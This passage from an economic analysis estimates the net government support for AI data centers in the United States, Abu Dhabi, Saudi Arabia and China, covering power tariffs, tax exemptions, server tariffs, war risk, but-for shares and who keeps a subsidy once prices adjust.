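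Gulf Construction puts TAQA's program of power plants and grid investment for this demand at about $10 billion, including the Al Dhafra plant and the round-the-clock solar project. At a capital recovery factor of 0.09, that costs $900 million a year. If customers bought all the power the two plants could make at 6.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would pay $1.1 billion a year, just enough to cover the investment and cheap gas. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would pay only about $90 million. Other customers can use some of the power in the meantime, but the state pays for whatever they don't need.

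The land is worth little by comparison. At the average American price for data center land, the return on the whole site would be about $28 million a year per gigawatt, or 0.3% of annualized cost, and desert land is probably cheaper.

Tax exemptions could be worth more. Companies in the UAE's free zones pay no tax on qualifying income, while the ordinary rate is 9%. If a 1 GW site earned $1 billion of taxable profit a year and all of it qualified, the exemption would be worth as much as a $99 million (1.2%) cut in ordinary costs. But since 2025 the UAE has applied a 15% minimum tax to large multinational groups, which would remove most of that benefit for a company that large.

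By late 2026 there was still no sign that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were running. They were due in the third quarter, a target that *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) attributes to the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. On October 26, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the 200 MW as expected in 2026, and a press release, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026), said the same three weeks later.

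### Humain and the Saudi offer

Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of computing in the kingdom. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business daily, reports that the company says it is on schedule despite the war. The planned capacity is about 13 times the country's total data center capacity, which was around 470 MW in 2026.

The terms of Humain's own sites may differ from the general offer to investors in MCIT's *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), from the communications ministry. The ministry promises:

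- more than 80 square kilometers of reserved land near power and water, with plots allocated in under two months;
- a building permit within two months of submitting a masterplan;
- temporary power in 6 months and a full grid connection in less than 27 to 30;
- no customs duty on AI chips for qualifying projects;
- further incentives that officials negotiate deal by deal.

The customs waiver may add nothing, because Saudi Arabia belongs to a WTO agreement that already sets the duty on most computer equipment at zero. If the Gulf states' usual 5% duty applied instead, the waiver would save $1.2 billion on $24 billion of servers and networking equipment, or $0.29 billion a year. The negotiated incentives could be worth more than everything else on the list, but an outsider cannot price them.

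The ministry also advertises 12.8 GW of available power, more than four times the 3 GW of AI data centers it hopes to have by 2030. If that power is available at the right places on the grid, a company could connect without waiting for new power plants. The promise of a full connection in under 30 months is less impressive, since the Carnegie model assumes 30 months for an American site that waits for the grid.

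### First in the queue

An American site usually has to wait its turn for a grid connection, but in Abu Dhabi, officials can direct the state's utilities to put AI sites first. EWEC, the state utility that buys power, adds the site to its demand forecast, decides which plants to buy from and controls which ones run, so it doesn't have to wait for high prices to attract a power plant developer. TAQA, another state utility, then builds the lines.

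TAQA and EWEC had financing for the Al Dhafra plant in place on December 30, 2025, less than eight months after the two presidents unveiled the campus. Chambers attributes this kind of speed to EWEC's central role in forecasting, planning and buying. The public bears the risk that the plant's intended customers will arrive late, because EWEC has committed to the plant for 24 years. Any factory or housing project that needed the same engineers and transformers also has to wait.

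In the Carnegie model, all this saves only two months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, excluding any effect of the war. They have only low to moderate confidence in their timelines outside the United States. Counting 22 months from May 2025 would put Stargate UAE's opening in March 2027, so missing the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with the estimate.

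In the model, a 100 MW site in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than an American one, or about $350 million. At $45 million to $59 million a month, the two months saved account for roughly a third of that. The rest must come from lower costs and taxes. Hot weather raises costs in both countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that cooling 100 MW costs $60 million more in a hot climate than in a cool place such as Finland. Using the earlier conversion from electricity prices, that equals about 1% of annualized cost, more than half of what Abu Dhabi's cheaper power saves.

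The ranking is also fragile. If the typical American project opened nine months sooner, the United States would overtake the UAE.

### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios:

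| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, as a share of capital spending per year | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the long war, the UAE falls from first to sixth among the ten countries.

Insurance alone can cost more than the cheap power saves. A premium of 0.5% on Epoch AI's $38 billion site would be $190 million a year, while Abu Dhabi's tariff saves $145 million compared with American prices. After the fighting started, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If that were an annual price and a company insured the whole site, it would pay $1.9 billion a year, or 22% of the site's annualized cost.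 Few companies would buy that much cover, and insurers were also offering less of it, so owners would have to bear much of the risk themselves.

The war disrupted shipping through the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, but this has a smaller effect because it mostly concerns building materials. Raising the $14 billion cost of buildings and power equipment by 10% adds $182 million a year, about the same as the lower insurance premium.

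The state has continued to invest since the Carnegie paper came out in June, and OGN's *Taqa reports 9.7pc rise in first-half 2026 net income* (2026) put the rise in TAQA's capital spending at 38% for the first half of the year. But in September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that officials were redesigning the campus. Its sources expected the first phase to continue with added protection, and the other 4 GW to move to several sites around the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls and blast-resistant concrete. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't determine how the changes would affect costs or timing.

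For the first gigawatt, the short-war scenario looks closest so far. The delay is still only months, but the added protection and insurance will cost money even if the site opens by the end of the year. The later phases could fare worse, because spreading them across emirates gives up part of what made the campus attractive. Each emirate has its own utility and connection rules. The mountains that officials are considering for the most sensitive data are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, where EWEC and TAQA don't run the system. At Dubai's published rate, electricity for a 1 GW site would cost $403 million a year more than in Abu Dhabi, though a customer that large would probably negotiate.

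Skilled workers may be as hard to secure as equipment. A G42 executive says in Semafor's *UAE AI development faces bottlenecks, execs say* that the conflict is deterring these workers from coming.

### Licenses for chips

This support is worth little without US export licenses, which companies need to ship the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf because the chips are American designs. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In October 2025, five months after the announcement, Maccioni (2025) reported that the campus deal was still unfinished because of security concerns about China. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, published on the promotional site UAE Preferred, says that Washington has since approved exports of advanced chips to G42.

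Approval for one company or phase doesn't guarantee chips for the next, so a company planning the remaining 4 GW has to allow for delay. At the Carnegie price for delay, a six-month wait for a license at a finished UAE site would cost about as much as the UAE's whole advantage over the United States.

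## Subtracting what governments add to the cost and finding the net figure

Tax breaks can lower the cost of a 1 GW American site by about 8.5%, but a tariff on its servers could raise the cost by just as much. A list of support is misleading if it leaves out the costs that the same governments impose. The net support rate includes both by subtracting all government-imposed costs from all support and dividing the result by what the computing would cost without either.

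### Tariffs on servers

Servers are 60% of the annualized cost of Epoch AI's site, so a tariff on them can outweigh every other charge. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. Exempt uses include American data centers, startups and research, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 and paid hardly any of the duty because of the data center exemption.

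That exemption covers only sites above 100 MW, and it may not last. The government was due to review it by July 1 but hadn't published anything by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with an exemption for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

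Since July 24 the United States has also charged 10 to 12.5% on many goods from 60 economies. Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026) explains that duties on Taiwanese goods total no more than 10%, and that Mexican goods are exempt if they meet the terms of the North American trade agreement. Servers are probably exempt too. Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301* (2026) finds that the government largely kept the exemptions from its earlier tariffs, and Reuters' *US exempts tech imports in tariff step back* (2025) shows that those exemptions covered all computers.

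A further round of tariffs is pending, with hearings beginning on January 25, 2027. In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies justified action (USTR, 2026). *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists proposed ceilings of 15% for Taiwan and 20% for China.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan would reduce the life-cycle value of a 100 MW site by $172 million if buyers paid 60% of the tariff and sellers absorbed the rest. A 5% tariff would reduce it by $43 million. Converted using the electricity price, as with delays, these losses equal 2.7% and 0.7% of annualized cost.

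A direct calculation gives a much larger figure. If buyers pay 60% of a 20% tariff, server prices rise by 12%, which adds $2.5 billion to the $21 billion of servers at a 1 GW site. With a capital recovery factor of 0.24, that is $0.60 billion a year, or 7% of the annualized cost. The Carnegie result would be consistent with a tariff that applied to about a third of the servers in each of three sets of chips, after the company deducted the expense from its taxable income. It would also be consistent with a tariff that applied to most of the first set and none of the replacements.

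CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a 25% tariff would amount to a 15.6% tax on building a data center. CCIA represents technology companies and wants to keep the exemption, but its percentage is sound. On Epoch AI's figures, a 25% tariff on $24 billion of servers and networking would be $6 billion, or 15.8% of the site's $38 billion cost. The yearly cost would be $1.44 billion. CCIA's claim that the tariff would put $900 billion of investment at risk is much less certain, because it depends on how many projects companies would cancel.

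The existing tariff exemption adds nothing to the net subsidy, because an analyst who lists it as $1.44 billion of support also has to list the tariff as an imposed cost of the same amount. Counted alone, the exemption would be worth more than three times as much as a full sales tax exemption. A site under 100 MW that has to pay the tariff bears the cost with no offsetting exemption.

### Steel, copper and transformers

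Steel, aluminum, copper and many products made from them have their own duties. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* notes that goods covered by those duties are exempt from the July tariff, so adding the rates would overstate the cost.

Power equipment for Epoch AI's site costs about $2.4 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. If metals make up a tenth of the other building costs, which is a guess, duties could affect about $3.6 billion of spending. A 10% price increase on that spending would cost $47 million a year, and a 25% increase $117 million. American manufacturers can raise their prices when imports become more expensive, so a company may pay part of this cost even if it buys nothing from abroad.

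Late delivery of transformers may cost more than the duty on them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list tariff uncertainty among the reasons delivery times have lengthened. If a late transformer holds up a finished building, a three-month delay costs a 1 GW site about $300 million in lost returns, more than a 10% duty on all its power equipment would.

### Limits on wind and solar

On December 4, 2026, new duties took effect on solar panels and the polysilicon they contain. For most imported panels, importers pay 15% of the value plus 38 cents per watt, according to Newsroom America. A watt of panels in a sunny place produces about 2.2 kilowatt-hours a year. At a capital recovery factor of 0.09, the 38-cent duty adds 1.6 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, and the 15% duty adds another 0.15 cents if the panel costs 25 cents per watt.

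A company that builds its own solar farm from imported panels pays the whole increase. Meta uses 300 MW of solar farms and batteries beside its data centers in Mesa, Arizona, and Google is building a Minnesota campus with 1.9 GW of wind, solar and storage. A site that buys ordinary grid power pays much less of it, because new solar is only part of the grid's supply.

Federal permitting can add to the cost too. In July 2025 the Interior Department began sending decisions on wind and solar projects to the secretary's office for review. A solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits were already the main obstacle to building on-site solar for data centers, because the panels need a lot of land. If fewer plants open, power becomes more expensive for everyone, and each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs a 1 GW site $71 million a year. The 2025 tax law phases out tax credits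 for new wind and solar farms, which raises the price of their power. This doesn't count as an imposed cost, because ending a subsidy only returns the price to its benchmark.

### Construction halts

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to halt construction of large new data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers sites that use 50 MW or more and lasts a year while officials write environmental standards, Leddy reports. Cities are considering halts too, and officials in Louisville and Lexington have called for one even though Kentucky has been expanding its tax breaks.

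A halt delays a project without adding a charge, so it belongs with the other estimates of time. A company that has committed to a New York site could lose 12 months, while one that is still choosing can go to Ohio or Pennsylvania and lose little time. If a company estimates a one in ten chance that a county will impose a one-year halt after work begins, its expected delay there is 1.2 months.

### Calculating the net support rate

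Suppose a company pays $100 for some computing after receiving $12 in tax breaks and paying $5 in duties. Without the breaks it would have paid $112, and without the duties either it would have paid $107. Its net support is $7, or 6.5% of $107. In general:

Neutral cost = amount paid + support − imposed costs

Net support rate = (support − imposed costs) ÷ neutral cost

For an American site, the amount paid is Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year, which already reflects sales and property tax breaks. Epoch's model leaves out tax on profits, but its figure can still serve as the cost when equipment is written off immediately. A company that deducts equipment at once saves 21% of the price in tax and later pays 21% of the income in tax, so it needs the same pre-tax return as it would with no profit tax. Without the immediate write-off, the cost would rise by the write-off's pre-tax value.

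All the amounts have to be yearly. A server tariff that adds $2.5 billion to the purchase price costs $0.60 billion a year if the company pays it again whenever it replaces the servers. If the government repeals the tariff before the first replacement, the company pays the $2.5 billion only once, which comes to $0.33 billion a year when spread over the life of the buildings with the factor of 0.13.

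The percentages subtracted must also be shares of annualized cost. Carnegie's $172 million tariff figure is 1.7% of the site's life-cycle value, so subtracting 1.7% instead of the 2.7% share of annualized cost would understate the tariff.

Some taxes are harder to classify. Kentucky exempts data center equipment from its 6% sales tax but charges the tax on data centers' energy, and most counties add 3% for schools. Together, the state and county taxes could cost a 1 GW site $53 million a year. Since Kentucky's energy tax also applies to some other businesses, it is better treated as a missing exemption than as an imposed cost. Virginia's new electricity tax is an imposed cost because it singles out data centers.

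### Two American sites

The table applies the method to a 1 GW site in a state with generous tax breaks and to an identical site in a state that has ended them. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year. The low case combines the least support with the highest imposed costs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Property tax abatement | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
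| Immediate write-off | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Electricity priced below cost | 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Tariffs on servers | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Duties on metals and power equipment | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Limits on wind and solar | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0 |
| **Net support, generous state** | **−0.28** | **0.79** | **1.03** |
| **Net support rate, generous state** | **−3%** | **8.5%** | **11%** |
| **Net support, state without breaks** | **−0.69** | **0.21** | **0.45** |
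| **Net support rate, state without breaks** | **−7%** | **2%** | **5%** |

In the middle case, adding $0.86 billion of support to the $8.5 billion gives an unsupported cost of $9.36 billion. Subtracting $0.07 billion of imposed costs leaves a neutral cost of $9.29 billion, which is the denominator in every column. Recalculating the denominator for each case would change the rates by only a few tenths of a point.

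The middle case assumes that the server exemption stays in place, that the site pays one cent less per kilowatt-hour than its power costs, and that limits on wind and solar add about a quarter of a cent to its power price. In the high case, the site still pays 8.34 cents on a grid where new supply costs 12 cents. In the low case, the state exempts only equipment, the county abates tax only on buildings, and the company earns too little profit to use more than half of the write-off. The company also pays 60% of a 20% server tariff, and limits on wind and solar add a full cent to its power price. The electricity and metal entries and the property tax terms are guesses.

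The middle case best describes a large site today, but its result depends more on the tariff exemption for servers than on anything a state does. Adding the low case's server tariff to the middle case would cut the generous state's rate from 8.5% to 2%. If USTR's proposed 15% tariff for Taiwan applied to every server and buyers paid all of it, it would cost $0.76 billion a year and almost exactly cancel the support. A 25% tariff on servers and networking, also paid in full by buyers, would lower the rate to −7%.

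The net rate also depends on the benchmark for sales tax. Under the factory benchmark, exempting equipment is ordinary treatment, so the $0.35 billion no longer counts as support and the generous state's middle rate falls to 5%. In the state without breaks, taxing the equipment becomes an imposed cost, and the rate falls to about −2%. A company choosing between the states faces the same $0.58 billion difference under either benchmark.

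Limits on new power plants can increase both a site's apparent support and the costs attributed to government. Suppose the limits raise the cost of new power from 11 to 12 cents, but the site still pays 8.34 cents. Its apparent support rises by a cent, to 3.66 cents. Because the government caused that increase, the extra cent must be subtracted as an imposed cost, which leaves net support at 2.66 cents.

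### A Chinese site

Chinese chips use more power, so an estimate for China has to compare the cost of the same amount of computing. That computing would cost roughly $7.3 billion a year with equipment at American prices, buildings at half the American price and inland power at 0.45 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The total includes a guess of $0.2 billion for other running costs.

If Chinese chips need 1.5 times the power of the chips they replace, the extra electricity costs $0.24 billion and the extra buildings and cooling cost $0.46 billion. A 20% power discount offsets $0.14 billion of this, and grid construction might be worth another $0.04 billion. The net support rate is then about −7%. The rate rises to about 1% if the chips need only 1.3 times the power and receive the largest reported discount, half off a price of 0.8 yuan.

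The rate is much lower, around −25% even with a 20% discount, if the chips need 2.5 times the power of current Nvidia systems. American export controls cause much of that cost, so the figure reflects the effect of all governments on the price of Chinese computing and is a poor measure of how much Beijing subsidizes it.

These estimates leave out any difference in chip prices. If Chinese equipment cost 10% more for the same computing, the net support rate would fall by another 8 percentage points, and it would rise by the same amount if the equipment cost 10% less. The power prices and the 30 to 50% increase in consumption come from published reports, but the other Chinese inputs are guesses, and even the sign of the middle estimate could be wrong.

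### A Gulf site

In Abu Dhabi, a 1 GW site's power tariff saves it $0.12 billion a year compared with the rate for government offices, and free land might save it another $0.03 billion. If officials required protection against attack that added 5% to the cost of buildings and power equipment, the site would pay an extra $0.09 billion a year. The net support rate would then be about 1%. The land value and the cost of protection are both guesses.

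The high case values gas at $9 and includes a profit tax exemption and the land, for a net rate of about 4%. In the low case, the tariff covers the full cost of power, the land is worth nothing, and protection adds 10% to construction costs, so the net rate is −2%. War insurance is counted separately because private insurers set its price. At 0.5% of capital a year, it would cost more than all the support in the middle case is worth.

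At the 3.2-cent tariff, Saudi support could reach about 5% if gas is worth $9, or 9% if oil is $70 a barrel, before subtracting any costs the government might impose in return.

The last column of this table compares each site's opening with the 24 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a typical American site.

| Site | Low | Middle | High | Difference in opening date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
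| Generous American state | −3% | 8.5% | 11% | up to 6 months sooner if grid reforms work |
| American state without breaks | −7% | 2% | 5% | the same, or 12 months later under a halt |
| China | −25% | −7% | 1% | about 6 months sooner if chips are available |
| Abu Dhabi | −2% | 1% | 4% | 2 months sooner before the war, 4 to 10 months later with war delays |

The net support rate should exclude the months gained because their value depends on the company's situation. At the top of the earlier range, gaining six months would make up for most of the tax breaks a state has ended, but a developer whose chips won't arrive for a year may not benefit at all.

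## Checking whether support adds computing capacity or only moves it

A net support rate of 8.5% means that governments make computing that much cheaper at a site in a generous American state, which doesn't necessarily lead anyone to build more. The tax break may have drawn the data center from a neighboring state, or the company may have planned to build there all along. And if lower costs make every company want more computing at once, the companies may only bid up the price of existing chips and grid connections.

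### One state's gain and the national total

The but-for share is the fraction of supported investment that would not have happened in that place without the support. Suppose a state gets 20 data centers with a tax exemption and would have gotten 14 without it. The exemption brought in six of the 20, so the but-for share is 30%. If five of those six would otherwise have been built in other states, the exemption added only one data center to the national total.

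The gap between the two effects can be much wider. Say a company has decided to build one site and is choosing between two equally good states. One offers an exemption and wins the site. The exemption's but-for share is 100%, but it has added nothing to total computing capacity. If the other state then copies the exemption, neither can repeal it alone without risking the site, but if both repealed it together, the company would still build in one of them.

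Moving a site can slightly change total computing capacity by changing when the site opens. A site opens sooner if it moves from a place with a seven-year wait for power to one with a two-year wait, and later if it moves the other way. Sales tax exemptions usually apply regardless of how soon a site can get power, so there is no reason to expect them to move sites to places with shorter waits.

### Virginia's 90%

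The best-known estimate for data centers comes from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) by JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission. JLARC estimated that the state's exemption had saved data centers about $400 million from fiscal 2010 to 2017, or 21% of their operating costs over 20 years. It then used a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country to convert that percentage into a but-for share, and estimated that "up to 90 percent" of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption.

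This prediction uses only costs, and JLARC warned that it leaves out everything else that affects where companies build. It also depends on which costs are counted. If $400 million is 21% of operating costs, those costs were about $1.9 billion. The data centers using the exemption had reported investments of about $11.6 billion by 2017, so the operating costs must leave out most of the buildings and equipment. Including that investment would reduce the exemption to about 3% of total cost, which should make the but-for share much lower.

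JLARC also interviewed data center companies, which put incentives among their top four location factors. All of them said the exemption decided their choice between sites with similar costs. Companies have a reason to praise a tax break they receive. Even if their answers are accurate, they are about where to build data centers, not how many to build.

*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Hardee, Hill and Shepherd, 2022) then adopted the 90% figure for Georgia because too few companies had claimed the state's exemption for it to release tax data. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) reports that about 90% of that state's industry uses its exemption. This is a different figure and not a but-for share, because a company can use a tax break without needing it.

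### Georgia's 30%

In December 2025, Justice and Shepherd's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* replaced Georgia's 90% figure with 30%. The two University of Georgia researchers, working for the state's auditor, had records of 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption, and a commercial database of data centers in all 50 states.

Justice and Shepherd used a fixed effects regression to test whether the industry grew more where a state had an exemption, based on changes within each state over time. This method removes the effect of a state's permanent advantages, such as its location. They also adjusted for electricity rates, wages and the supply of workers.

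The method has three weaknesses here:

- It measures jobs, which the researchers estimated from floor space. An AI site fits far more computing into each square foot than an older data center, so 30% of the jobs may not be 30% of the computing.
- Legislators may pass an exemption just as companies are becoming interested in their state, and the regression would then credit the exemption with growth that was already coming. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026) found that counties with data centers had been growing faster than others before the sites arrived.
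- Comparing states can count a relocation twice. If two states would each have had ten sites and an exemption moves two of them, one state ends up with 12 and the other with eight. The gap is four, although the exemption brought in only two and added none to the total.

With 50 states, the losses are spread across more states, so there is less double counting. But the comparison still can't show how many sites would have existed nationally without the support.

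The fall from 90% to 30% mostly reflects the change in method, so it is poor evidence that the exemption became two-thirds less effective in three years. The 30% figure is more credible because it is at least based on data about where companies built.

The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) notes that Georgia gives up revenue on every qualifying project, including the 70% that would have come anyway. At its 4% rate, the state loses $1 of tax on every $25 of equipment, of which $7.50 came to Georgia because of the exemption. If only one-sixth of that $7.50 was new to the country, as in the example of 20 data centers, each dollar of lost tax added $1.25 of equipment nationally.

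### Minnesota's falling share

In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) applied the same kind of model to Minnesota and found that the but-for share had fallen from 50% to 24% as other states competed harder. Their summary dates the fall to 2013–2024, while the main text gives 2011–2025. The result isn't an independent check on Georgia's, since the researchers, database and method are the same. Justice and Shepherd also considered the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison state from a mix of real ones, but rejected it over concerns about its validity and the available data.

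The decline suggests that much of Minnesota's early gain came from sites that companies would otherwise have built in other states. If the exemption had mainly led companies to build sites they would not otherwise have built anywhere, similar exemptions in neighboring states should have weakened its effect less.

Minnesota might still lose a lot by repealing its exemption. In 2019 companies told JLARC that incentives had become more important as more states offered them. Justice and Shepherd think that an exemption probably wouldn't put a state on a company's shortlist, but that the lack of one could take it off. Once most states have an exemption, being the only state without one could still drive companies away, even though offering one attracts little attention.

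### Incentives in general

Bartik's survey of the research gives much lower shares than JLARC got from his scale. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of American business incentives and concluded that typical ones change between 2% and 25% of companies' decisions. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* gives the medians:

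| Estimates | Median but-for share |
|---|---|
| Probably too high | 23.5% |
| No obvious bias | 3.4% |
| All 34 | 12.7% |

Most of the estimates were in the first group. An estimate can be too high if it is based on companies that were already preparing to expand when they received the incentive.

The survey covers many industries and incentives of ordinary size. Data centers may respond more strongly because they spend heavily on taxable equipment and can often serve customers in other states. A share of 24% to 30%, around the top of Bartik's range, is therefore plausible, but a share of 90% would need much better evidence than a cost scale.

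### The industry's case

The industry argues that large sites avoid states that tax their equipment. An industry-commissioned study by Econsult Solutions (2019) reported that Pennsylvania's share of national data center jobs had fallen from 3.8% to 2.8% since 2008, while 25 states created new incentives. Pennsylvania offered only a rebate, capped at $5 million a year. At a 6% tax rate, that would cover the tax on $83 million of equipment, enough for about 3.5 MW of AI computing at today's prices.

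Companies can easily avoid the tax by choosing another state, since 38 states exempt new data center equipment or have no general sales tax, according to the National Taxpayers Union. Companies unanimously told JLARC that Virginia would find it harder to attract and keep data centers if its exemption expired. They compare costs over 15 to 20 years, so even a distant expiry date can matter. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, cites JLARC's work as confirmation that the exemption is effective. Mandel (2025) argues in *The Data Center Boom* that states without exemptions would get less investment, but he doesn't estimate how much less.

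This is a good argument that exemptions affect where companies build. Most states offer one, so a company has little reason to accept a 4 to 5% higher cost in a state that doesn't. But when Pennsylvania's share of the industry falls, the other states' combined share rises by the same amount, so these figures aren't evidence that exemptions made the industry larger.

An exemption doesn't guarantee construction either. The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) found that data center owners had claimed only four certificates, and tenants six, under the state's exemption for urban counties. In the Brookings study, the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright estimate that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with sites built by the big cloud and AI companies, and 62% in counties with colocation sites. They say that power, land and fiber decide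 where the big companies build, but their study was designed to measure jobs and doesn't test that claim directly.

Taxes on servers may be getting harder to avoid. Moore (2026), in *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, counts more than a dozen states that are curtailing or rewriting their exemptions. If nearly all states taxed servers, companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving within the country, and it would begin to affect how much they build.

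### Who keeps the money

The incidence of a subsidy is who ends up with the money after prices adjust. Suppose companies want 10 GW of new computing when it costs them $10 billion a year per gigawatt, and one more gigawatt for each $1 billion drop in that cost. The government then pays them $1 billion a year for each gigawatt they buy.

| How supply responds | Sellers receive per GW | Buyers pay after support | Amount built |
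|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 GW | $11 billion | $10 billion | 10 GW |
| One more GW for each $1 billion rise in price | $10.5 billion | $9.5 billion | 10.5 GW |
| As much as anyone wants at $10 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion | 11 GW |

In the first row, companies would like 11 GW at the subsidized price, but only 10 GW exists. They outbid each other until the price reaches $11 billion, which leaves them paying what they paid before. The sellers keep the whole subsidy, and nobody builds anything extra. When every buyer gets the support, the general rule is:

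Part reaching buyers = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

Each response is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. In the middle row, the two responses are equal, so buyers keep half.

The money goes to whoever controls the scarce input, no matter which bill the government cuts. If chips are scarce and a state lowers electricity prices, companies can spend the savings on outbidding each other for chips. If grid connections are scarce, a tax break on chips can end up with landowners. The 2,500 acres for a 1 GW site would cost about $610 million at the average price for American data center land. A 6% sales tax exemption on the site's first set of equipment is worth $1.45 billion. If the only available site with enough power is in a state with an exemption, its owner could raise the price by up to $1.45 billion and leave the company no worse off than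 if it had paid the tax. Competition from other sites would reduce that sum.

Regulators set most utility rates, so utilities have less freedom to raise prices. Extra demand for connections therefore makes the queue longer, and the companies already connected gain the most.

The result is different if only one company gets the support. Suppose it buys 5% of all chips, supply is fixed and every buyer responds to price in the same way. Each dollar of support per chip raises the chip's price by 5 cents, so the company keeps 95 cents. It buys more chips, and everyone else gets fewer. Support can also move chips between countries in this way. If American sites bought 70% of the world's AI chips and all received the support, they would keep 30 cents of each dollar, while foreign buyers would pay 70 cents more per chip.

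State evaluations barely address this question. Minnesota law requires an incidence analysis for large tax breaks, but Justice and Shepherd had no analysis specific to data centers. They assumed the benefits follow the general pattern for sales tax on businesses, where people outside the state bear about a third of the tax and the richest tenth of households bear more than a fifth. That pattern covers taxpayers in general, so it can't show how much of the benefit chip makers and landowners keep.

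### What is scarce in late 2026

Power is the clearest shortage. PJM's July auction fell short of its target even at the highest price the rules allowed, and attracted little new supply. According to Brookings, the annual cost of power supply in the region had earlier jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. When prices rise that much and supply barely grows, most of the money goes to the owners of existing plants.

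The shortage won't end quickly. JLARC found that, even ignoring Virginia's clean energy requirements, developers would have to build a large gas plant about every two years for 15 years to meet just half of the state's forecast demand. Large gas turbines are also scarce, so a subsidy for on-site power today would mostly help buyers compete for places in the queue for them. Manufacturers can expand their factories, but not in time for a site that opens next year.

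For chips, the best evidence is the rental price of computing. The Carnegie model assumes that a new 100 MW site initially earns $2.4 billion a year, while Epoch AI's model puts the annualized cost of such a site at about $0.85 billion. Large customers probably pay less than the Carnegie model assumes, and rents fall as chips age, but half the assumed revenue would still cover the site's cost. If companies could build as much as they liked, competition would push rents down toward cost, so computing is clearly scarce. The rental price can't show how much of the shortage comes from chips and how much from power.

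A developer that rents computing pays the market price, even if the owner receives a tax break. A company that trains on its own chips still gives up the market rent it could have earned from them. Until new capacity opens, a tax break may therefore raise the owner's profit without making another hour of training cheaper.

Some support relieves the shortage directly. If a utility finishes substations sooner or a regulator shortens the wait for every applicant, more computing can open that year. A tax break only gives companies more money to compete for the same grid connections.

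### Adjusting the net support rate

Before using the net support rate to judge the size of a training run, an estimator should multiply it by the part of the support that reaches the buyer of computing:

Support reaching the buyer = net support rate × part reaching the buyer

A data center that would have come to Georgia anyway gets the same tax break as one that came because of the exemption, so the but-for share (the share that the exemption attracted) doesn't belong in this calculation.

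Nobody has measured how much of the support reaches buyers of AI computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in the Carnegie model that buyers bear 60% of a server tariff. If so, buyers should also keep about 60% of a tax cut that applies to the same servers across the whole market. For the next year or two, 60% is a reasonable upper estimate, and the lower estimate is zero if suppliers can't deliver anything more. By the early 2030s, new power plants and factories should let buyers keep a larger share.

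| Situation | Part reaching the buyer | What 8.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Support for all American sites, runs in 2027 | 0 to 0.6, middle 0.3 | 0 to 5%, middle 2.6% |
| Support for all American sites, early 2030s | 0.5 to 1 | 4 to 8.5% |
| Special support for one company with 5% of purchases | about 0.95 | 8% |

These parts are judgments, except for the 60%. The last row applies only to support that rivals can't get, such as a negotiated power price. Most large companies can claim the ordinary state exemptions, so these exemptions belong in the first two rows.

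The estimator should not adjust an entry that already counts only the buyer's part. For example, the $0.60 billion server tariff in the low case is already 60% of the full charge, so the estimator should adjust only the other entries before adding them to it.

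## Calculating how far the support moves the stopping point

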